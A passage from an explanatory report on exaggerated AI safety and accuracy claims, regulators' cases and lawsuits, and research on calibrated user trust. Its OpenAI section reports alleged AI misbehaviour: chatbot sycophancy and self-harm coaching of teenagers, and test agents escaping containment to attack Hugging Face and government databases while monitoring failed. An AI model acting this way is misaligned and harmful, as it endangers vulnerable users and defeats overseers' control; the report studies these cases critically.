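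The FTC alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias, and inadequate support for its claim about photographs. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the training set contained images of about 100,000 people, not millions. It also reports that results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests face-recognition software, undermined the company's claims.

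Even a good test could not have supported a claim of zero bias, because no finite test can rule out a very small gap. Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 women and 1,000 men and finds an error rate of exactly 1% in both groups. Because of chance variation, these results would still be consistent with a true gap of almost 0.9 percentage points in either direction, nearly as large as the error rate itself. The company could honestly say that it had found no difference and that any gap was probably smaller than 0.9 points.

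A biased system could lock some residents out more often than others, or more easily mistake a stranger for one of those residents. But the FTC's case was about missing evidence, and a company can lack evidence for a claim that is roughly true. That is IntelliVision's best defence. No hearing tested the allegations, because the company had already agreed to settle when the FTC announced its complaint.

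In January 2025, the FTC finalized its order barring IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, so it will also apply to future versions of the software.

### Workado's text detector

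Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as over 98% accurate across "all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). It also told customers that its developers had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to make the detector more accurate for ordinary users. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

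In independent testing, the detector correctly classified general-purpose text as human-written or machine-written 53% of the time. Tossing a coin would average 50%.

The difference matters most when the detector flags something. Suppose a magazine editor receives 100 articles, 20 of them written by a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine writing. At 98% accuracy, about 92% of the flagged articles would be machine-written, so the editor could reasonably challenge their writers. At 53% accuracy, only 22% of the flagged articles would be machine-written, hardly more than the 20% the editor would have assumed without a detector. The detector would flag 48 articles, 38 of them written by people.

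Errors like these could lead to false accusations against honest writers, though the FTC's case rested on the gap between advertised and tested accuracy rather than on documented injury. Workado's 98% figure did come from a real test on academic text, so a university that used the detector only on academic essays might have got close to that accuracy. But the company promoted the detector for every type of text.

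Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the company can still sell the detector. *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (Dori, 2025) reports that Workado must keep records of the evidence for its accuracy claims and of how it tests its products, tell subscribers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports for three years. The record-keeping may help most, because an investigator who doubts a later accuracy figure can ask to see the test behind it.

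### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads patients' records and drafts summaries for hospital staff. It advertised that the software "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes" for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", and that its "severe hallucination rate" was less than one in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers.

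Pieces supported its advertised error rate with measures and benchmarks it had developed itself (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The Texas attorney general called the rate "likely inaccurate" and said the claims "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law. This language is weaker than what the FTC used about Workado, and Texas did not offer its own error rate.

A hospital couldn't have judged the figure without knowing what Pieces was counting. If the rate meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54. If it meant one per 100,000 statements and each summary made 50 statements, there could be up to 2,700. A doctor deciding whether to reread a summary would also want to know which errors counted as severe, since a missing allergy surely would but a wrong date might not.

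A rate this low is also very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contain severe errors, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes per summary, that would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Checking 3,000 summaries would take 250 hours and, if none had severe errors, would support a more modest claim of fewer than one in 1,000.

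Pieces and Texas agreed on an "assurance of voluntary compliance" and asked a court to approve it in late August 2024. Texas gave up its claims over the advertised rates, and Pieces denied breaking the law. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company must clearly explain what its measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It also promised to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on its products. Those duties address the ambiguity in the advertised figure better than a simple ban would, because an explained error rate helps a hospital decide what to check.

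Pieces defended itself more firmly than the other firms that settled. It told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately, and made the agreement to show leadership and transparency. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The dispute was about whether the hallucination rate was accurate, not about an injured patient. The agreement lasts five years, until 2029, but Pieces says the state can end it early if asked.

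### Legal research tools without hallucinations

General chatbots sometimes invent court cases, so companies that sell research software to lawyers have a strong reason to promise that their products do not. In 2023 LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. Thomson Reuters advertised that its method would avoid hallucinations, and Casetext said its method would eliminate them. The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

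*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) describes the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, for which the researchers committed to a method before seeing any results. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

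The companies could therefore have truthfully advertised that their tools made fewer errors than a chatbot. Lawyers who knew this would have had reason to use the tools and to keep checking the answers, but those who believed there were no hallucinations had no reason to check. At an error rate of 17%, someone who asked ten questions had about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

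LexisNexis can partly defend its claim because it guaranteed only the citations, not whole answers. An answer can cite a real case and still misdescribe what the judge decided. But many lawyers would probably have read "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answer. The defence is weaker for the broader claims about avoiding or eliminating hallucinations, although Casetext's own product was not among those tested.

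These results are a research finding, so they carry no penalty, and the researchers measured errors rather than losses to clients. The results are more than two years old, and the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so the figures are not a sound basis for judging the products on sale today. They are still good evidence about the advertising of 2023, which lawyers could not easily check because the systems were closed to outsiders.

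### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla's case concerned the names under which it sold its driver-assistance systems, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Drivers using Autopilot still had to stay attentive, and the evidence that mattered was that Tesla knew this.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers, and administrative law judge Juliet Cox agreed. She found that Tesla had for years "misrepresented the level of automation currently available" in its cars, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*. The DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted her decision on 16 December 2025. The accusation therefore led to a finding against Tesla, while the accusations against the four firms that settled were never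 decided.

In the IIHS survey of drivers, nearly half thought the name "Autopilot" meant they could safely take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's supporters can point out that a plane's autopilot also needs a pilot to watch it, but car buyers aren't pilots. California's case was about marketing and did not settle whether the names had caused any particular crash.

Cox recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV held off to give the company time to change its marketing. Gülen (2025) reported in *Tesla is given 60 days to fix deceptive Autopilot marketing* that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed the order and said sales would continue uninterrupted. Sales did continue, and the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its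 vehicles in the state and would keep its licences.

The change protects future buyers in California from one misleading word, but it does much less for people who already own the cars and based their expectations on the old name.

### How the claims outran the evidence

| Product | What the firm told buyers | What others found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items, as the FTC describes the claim | 58% of knives detected in a 2021 field test | Settled, neither admitting nor denying |
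| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | No evidence for the claim, according to the FTC | Settled before a hearing |
| Workado | Over 98% accurate on all types of text | 53% accurate on general text | Settled without a court ruling |
| Pieces | Under one severe hallucination in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate", according to Texas | Settled, denying wrongdoing |
| Legal research tools | Hallucinations avoided, or citations free of them | Hallucinations 17% to 33% of the time | Measured by researchers |
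| Tesla | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Names misrepresented the level of automation | Decided by a judge and the DMV |

If the FTC is right, IntelliVision had no test to support its claim about bias. The substantiation rule applies most directly to cases like this, because the only question is whether the firm has evidence. A buyer can also discover the problem by asking to see the test.

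Workado's product was tested under easier conditions than its customers faced. A buyer who asked for evidence would have received a real result and might have been satisfied, so it is more useful to ask what kind of text the testers used. The conditions in Evolv's stadium test may also have been easier than a school's, since football fans seldom carry laptops and binders. But Evolv's test had already found serious weaknesses that the public report left out, so only the full results would have helped a school.

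Buyers could not interpret Pieces's figure. If the underlying measurements were sound, explaining the figure might have been enough to make the claim acceptable.

Tesla used a name, and the legal research companies a phrase, that implied more than their products could do. Evolv's "weapons detection" also implies too much, since the scanner senses metal objects and has to infer which are weapons. Asking for test results is less useful here because a name contains no figure that a test could contradict. A survey of what buyers think the words mean would reveal more.

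These cases give some support to the demand for independent proof. Outsiders tested Workado's detector and the legal research tools and found that they performed far worse than advertised. But Evolv also advertised independent proof. To check such a claim, buyers need to know who designed the test, who paid for it and who could edit the report.

### What exposure cost the companies

A firm is more likely to make honest claims if false ones are likely to be exposed and exposure is expensive. None of the settlements described here took a product off the market. Workado had to write to its subscribers, Pieces had to explain its figures, and Tesla avoided its suspension by dropping a word from its marketing in one state.

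Evolv reported $19.6 million in unusual legal and regulatory costs for 2024 and 2025 combined, about 8% of its revenue in those years. But an internal investigation during the same period led Evolv to restate its past accounts, so the marketing case may have caused only a small part of that total. Evolv also lost any contracts the schools cancelled.

Evolv's 40% growth in 2025 shows that a public case over safety claims doesn't always drive customers away, though the company might have grown faster without it. Some customers may have known about the scanner's limits and decided it was still worth buying, which is how calibrated trust is supposed to work. Telling them apart from customers who had never heard of the case would require asking how many knives they expect the scanner to miss.

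### How common such claims are

These cases can't show how often companies exaggerate the safety of AI products, because regulators investigate firms they already suspect and prefer claims they can disprove. Claims like "98% accurate" and "zero bias" are easy to challenge because one test or one missing document can settle the matter. "Designed with safety in mind" is much harder to challenge, even if it leaves customers just as overconfident.

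Chance also affects which failures are discovered. The full results of Evolv's stadium test became public by mistake, and a stabbing revealed that the scanner had missed a knife. A product whose failures lead to no leaked report or visible victim may never be investigated.

The study of legal research tools comes closer to a fair sample, because the researchers tested leading products in one field without waiting for complaints. All three products fell short of their companies' claims. But three products from two companies are far too few to represent AI products in general, and the researchers tested them partly because the companies had made bold claims.

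A better estimate would start with a list of every AI product sold with a measurable safety claim. Researchers would pick some at random and test each under the conditions its buyers face. If 20 of 100 tested claims failed, the true share of failing claims would probably be between 13% and 29%. This estimate would still leave out vaguer claims, and it would count a scanner that missed slightly more knives than advertised the same as a detector that did little better than chance.

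## Lawsuits over AI developers' safety assurances

The FTC could challenge Workado's accuracy figure with a single test. Developers of general chatbots usually describe safety in broader terms, which are harder to check. In 2026 at least a dozen US states sued OpenAI, most of them alleging that it misled the public about safety. OpenAI defends its protections.

Florida sued in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Texas followed on 23 October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*). California sued on 16 November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*), and Oregon's suit was public by early December. The Associated Press reported in September that the FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation could matter most for advertising, because under the FTC's substantiation rule, the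 agency could win by showing that OpenAI had no evidence for a claim, without proving that ChatGPT is unsafe.

### Florida's complaint

The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe for families and reliable for almost any task while knowing that it was neither. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind" from OpenAI's web page about ChatGPT's parental controls, and its text begins with "Not so", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

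| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida sets against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm or a family food business, and GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | A study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events misrepresented the news |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | A study in which people who used AI misjudged their condition as often as people who did not |
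| The parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Parents get alerts only if they link their account to the child's, and the free version has no age check |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI allegedly gave its GPT-4o model one week of safety testing instead of months |

The 45% figure covers several chatbots, so it isn't ChatGPT's error rate. If one of four chatbots got 75% of its answers wrong and the other three got 35% wrong, the average would also be 45%. The study was about news, but Florida applies it to advertisements about farming and small businesses. Workado made a similar mistake when it applied a result from one kind of text to every kind.

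The medical study is closer to what OpenAI advertised, because it tested ordinary people with health questions. When two of them described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The overall result suggests that consulting AI didn't help these people, but it doesn't show that they would have done better by guessing on their own.

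Florida also objects that the advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A warning elsewhere would be a good answer to this objection only if people noticed it before they relied on ChatGPT. Courts have fined lawyers $10,000 in California and $5,000 in New York after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Those lawyers clearly trusted ChatGPT too much, but they may never have seen an advertisement for it.

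The evidence about parental alerts is more specific. Suppose parents have linked a share *l* of teenagers' accounts, and the system sends an alert for a share *s* of the dangerous conversations on those accounts. If such conversations are equally common on linked and unlinked accounts, parents hear about a share

*l* × *s*

of them. If parents have linked a quarter of the accounts and the system catches 80% of dangerous conversations, parents hear about only 20%. Even perfect detection would raise this to just 25%. Oregon's suit concerns the same alerts, and Nair (2026), in *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*, also points out that a parent has to link an account first.

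Florida's complaint cites an August 2025 test, before the parental controls existed, in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. The complaint also describes deaths and violent crimes that followed conversations with ChatGPT.

Florida's account of OpenAI's safety testing relies largely on press reports and former employees. The state alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, but gave it only 1% to 2%. This should be the easiest accusation to check, because OpenAI promised a specific share and its records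 would show how much computing the team used. The answer would also depend on what period the promise covered.

"Built with safety in mind" is much harder to disprove because it describes an intention. OpenAI could have had safety in mind and still built controls that miss most crises. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The case may therefore depend on what parents took the words to mean. In the Firestone case, the tyre company's own survey helped settle what consumers took its words to mean, and a survey of parents could do the same here.

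### An agreeable chatbot as a misleading claim

Eight states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The states also say the design encouraged emotional dependence (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

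If the states are right, a chatbot's manner can mislead people even when every advertisement for it is true. Someone who feels understood may conclude that the advice is good, although a warm tone is not evidence of accuracy. Florida similarly alleges that OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT as having human qualities by having it write "I" and use emotional language. The substantiation rule is of little use against this because a tone is not a factual claim that a test could support.

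Experiments support part of the states' argument. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies made people trust a chatbot more even when its advice was worse, and OpenAI has admitted that its GPT-4o update in 2025 was sycophantic. But neither shows that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust. Training a model on users' ratings could make it agreeable without anyone intending it.

Florida can seek its largest civil penalties by showing that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state does not have to prove intent. After its admission about GPT-4o, OpenAI can hardly claim that it did not know ChatGPT could be sycophantic.

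Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because people may mostly ask questions whose right answer is yes. Cheng and colleagues had better evidence because they compared the models' answers with people's answers about the same situations.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their eight suits, use the same lawyers and repeat large identical passages. Because the suits don't come from eight separate investigations, each adds little evidence to the others. They still increase OpenAI's legal risk, because each state sued in its own courts and OpenAI would have to win all eight cases to avoid liability entirely.

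### Whether the claims describe today's product

The states may be suing over a product that OpenAI has since changed. All of their allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous.

Some evidence on this point comes from outside the lawsuits. Common Sense Media tested the new ChatGPT for Teens and published its results a week before the eight states sued. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the product failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that its safeguards were not working as OpenAI had promised.

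These results are better evidence about the current product than most of what the states offer, because the testers checked features that OpenAI had just advertised. But they come from one group's test accounts, and OpenAI has said that the parental controls may not have been fully active during most of the testing. Repeating the tests on accounts linked for a month would show whether inactive controls explain the missing alerts.

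### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the eight states by describing its safeguards and how teenagers use ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. OpenAI says it designed the teenage version to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

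These figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT in ordinary ways, but they are weak evidence about those most at risk. If 95% of teenagers spent eight minutes a day on it and the other 5% spent two hours, the average would be 13.6 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night and would still count among the nine in ten.

OpenAI also says that no system is perfect, Stanciuc reports. That is true, and calling a safety feature misleading because of a single failure would be unfair. But the states complain about what OpenAI led people to expect. A parent who had read that the alerts miss some crises would have a reason to keep asking questions at home, and OpenAI's reply would be stronger if the company had published how many crises the alerts miss.

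When Florida sued OpenAI, the company said it had "industry leading protections", according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A company's protections can be the best in its industry and still be poor. The phrase is also a new safety claim, and supporting it would require testing several companies' chatbots.

OpenAI wants states to write rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. Such rules would suit OpenAI, but its position is also reasonable. If a court forced only OpenAI to make its chatbot less agreeable, some users would probably switch to a more flattering rival.

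### California's suit over contained testing

California's case is about how OpenAI tests models before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General argues that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments.

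The evidence is strongest on monitoring. According to California, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the monitoring failed on that occasion. California also needs to show what OpenAI knew when it made the assurances to prove that they were misleading at the time. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment had flaws, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

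California says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. If it ran 80,000 tests, for example, it lost control in about one in 1,000. But outsiders whose computers an escaped agent might attack have more reason to care about the total than the rate, because every test adds to their risk.

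In October, before California sued, OpenAI said a review of its "misaligned models" had found nothing close to the July incident. California's complaint describes several similar attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information. Both accounts could be true if the other attacks were smaller. California says it can't tell how serious they were, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

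Calibrated trust does little to help the people at risk in this case. Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's experiments the way a parent who distrusts ChatGPT can keep a child off it. This strengthens the case for independent proof, and Arkansas has asked for something similar. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

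### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers that break it face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

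The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would therefore normally fall outside the rule, though a false claim about containing agents that can hack other companies might fall within it. In its complaint against OpenAI, California cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no such threshold.

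### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

The settlements with Evolv, Workado and the other product makers cost them little. The state suits could cost OpenAI far more, but the total depends on how courts count violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Arkansas is seeking the same amount, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person.

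ChatGPT was bringing in about $2 billion a month in spring 2026, according to Route Fifty. The table shows how long ChatGPT would take at that rate to bring in the amount of several penalties, including two that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced over children's safety in August 2026.

| Penalty | Amount | Time for ChatGPT to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|
| One wilful violation in Florida | $10,000 | 13 seconds |
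| One violation of SB 53, at most | $1 million | 22 minutes |
| New Mexico's order against Meta | $567 million | About 9 days |
| Meta's settlement with nearly every state | $18 billion | 9 months |

If a Florida court counted 500 misleading advertisements as 500 violations, the maximum penalty would be $5 million, or less than two hours of revenue. If it counted one violation for each of a million users in the state, the maximum would be $10 billion, or five months of revenue. Such a wide range of penalties for the same conduct makes it hard for a firm to know how careful to be.

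A firm's choice also depends on how likely it is to be caught. Under the earlier condition, honest safety work pays when C < q(V + P). Suppose a safety claim raises ChatGPT's revenue by 1% for a year, or about $240 million (V), and making the claim true would cost $100 million (C). If the chance of exposure (q) is 20%, honesty pays only when the penalty (P) is above $260 million. That would take 26,000 violations at $10,000 each, or 260 at SB 53's maximum.

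Meta's settlement was far above that level, so states acting together can impose penalties large enough to matter. It also required Meta to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. But the settlement ended a trial over social media addiction, so it is a precedent for penalising harmful design more than false safety claims. Fortune reports that Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, which suggests that it didn't want to bear their cost alone.

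Some evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit changes what firms do. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI. By May, some chatbot companies had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Such changes may not make users safer, because a company could prepare by rewriting its terms of use instead of fixing its product.

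OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after a family sued it over their son's death. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 while facing what ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) called "a string of lawsuits". OpenAI may have planned both before the suits, so the timing is only weak evidence of deterrence. Each launch also gave OpenAI a new safety feature to advertise. Florida's complaint then challenged OpenAI's claims about the parental controls, and Common Sense Media found faults in ChatGPT for Teens. Lawsuits may push a firm to add protections faster than it can make them reliable.

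### Whether liability teaches firms to say less

Florida's complaint shows how candour can hurt a firm in court. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes the warning as evidence that OpenAI has known of the danger for years. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". California likewise uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times.

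Other developers may conclude that they should write down less. Suppose a firm finds that its parental alerts miss one crisis in five. Publishing the result would earn it $5 million in goodwill from careful buyers but add $8 million to its expected legal costs, because plaintiffs could prove that it knew. The firm would therefore lose $3 million by publishing. If a law required it to publish but set a maximum penalty of $1 million for staying silent, the firm would still lose less by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught. Worse, a firm that expects to lose money by publishing a bad result may decide not to run the test.

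Firms can also protect themselves by making vaguer claims, as Evolv did when it stopped saying that its scanners "reliably detect" weapons. If courts punish only claims that a test can disprove, more companies will do the same, and buyers will have less information for judging their products.

But silence is not a complete defence against these suits. Besides accusing OpenAI of making false statements, Florida is suing it for failure to warn, negligence and unsafe design, and a firm that said nothing about safety could still lose on those three claims. The risk that firms will say less is greatest under laws that punish false statements without requiring true ones. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by making large developers publish their safety frameworks, and its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a firm that tested carefully but turned out to be wrong.

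Florida can also cite the GPT-4 report against OpenAI with some fairness, because OpenAI put the warning in a technical document that few parents would read and allegedly left such warnings out of its advertisements to families. A firm could address this criticism by putting the same warning in both places. If parents had read next to "Built with safety in mind" that the alerts miss one crisis in five, they could hardly say that the company had hidden it, although a family whose child was harmed might still sue over the alerts themselves.

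## Whether calibrated trust can be designed and sold

A company that wants its customers' trust to match its product's reliability needs a method that works and a reason to use it. Lowering trust is easy, but it is much harder to get people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. The arithmetic is the same as for a badge that raises trust, but in reverse. If a product is right 75% of the time, a new design improves decisions overall only if users' gain in accuracy on wrong advice is more than three times their loss on right advice. If the product is right 90% of the time, the gain must be more than nine times the loss, so a more reliable product needs a more precise method.

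### Making people think before they accept an answer

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt users so that they think about a question before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. In one design, people chose before seeing the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

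| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, though people did even better on those questions with no AI at all. The averages imply that accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and fell by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%, on the rest. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed.

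If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. It would still have been worthwhile if a mistake caused by wrong advice did at least 2.4 times as much harm as a mistake caused by ignoring right advice. That difference in harm is plausible for a medical product, but less so for one that suggests recipes.

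Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A company may achieve more by making answers easy to check than by making people pause. For example, an invoice-reading tool could show each extracted amount beside the line it came from.

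Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions. The group asked about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group asked about changed steps accepted it most often, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions.

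A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes even that result doubtful. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback for people asked about assumptions were less than half the odds for people asked nothing. The two analyses contradict each other, although the paper treats them as consistent.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Companies add warnings more often than quizzes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with its uncertain words highlighted, and some as hints that didn't state the answer.

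People followed both wrong and right advice less often, so the changes generally did not make their reliance more appropriate. The disclaimer did help on the logic questions, but not on the bean task. Hints made people better at keeping their own right answers, but took much longer to read. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice.

Cutting all reliance equally is a poor bargain with a good product, because most of the advice that people then reject will be right.

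### Telling people where a product fails

A more specific warning might work better, because people would know when to be careful. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 people in the UK, who looked at an AI system's verdicts on 15 skin lesions. Each verdict came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced it. One group saw no examples before starting. Other groups saw confident verdicts, unconfident verdicts, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the verdict on the same lesion.

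Disclosing this weakness did not reduce trust, which offers some reassurance to companies that fear candour will frighten customers away. People who saw examples and were warned about the weakness gave the verdicts an average trust rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. The warning itself may have had very little effect, since people who saw the same kinds of example without it averaged about 71, which was not significantly different from 73.

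Whether disclosure improved calibration is less clear. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six measures of the AI's performance. The gap between rating and performance differed significantly between the warned group and the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. They count this as partial support for disclosing limitations.

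People's trust was no better calibrated after 15 cases of practice. Ventura and colleagues report that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and they think people picked up on the AI's quality. But much of that figure could arise even if nobody noticed the AI's quality. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, for example, they would look calibrated when the AI was right 70% of the time and too trusting when it was right 50% of the time. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

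### What models know and what users think they know

When a language model answers a question, it assigns probabilities to the possible answers. These probabilities often indicate which answers a user should doubt, which a general warning can't do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recorded these probabilities for three models. They then showed 301 people answers and explanations from the models, without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

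To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total number. If someone is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 50% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. People's error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

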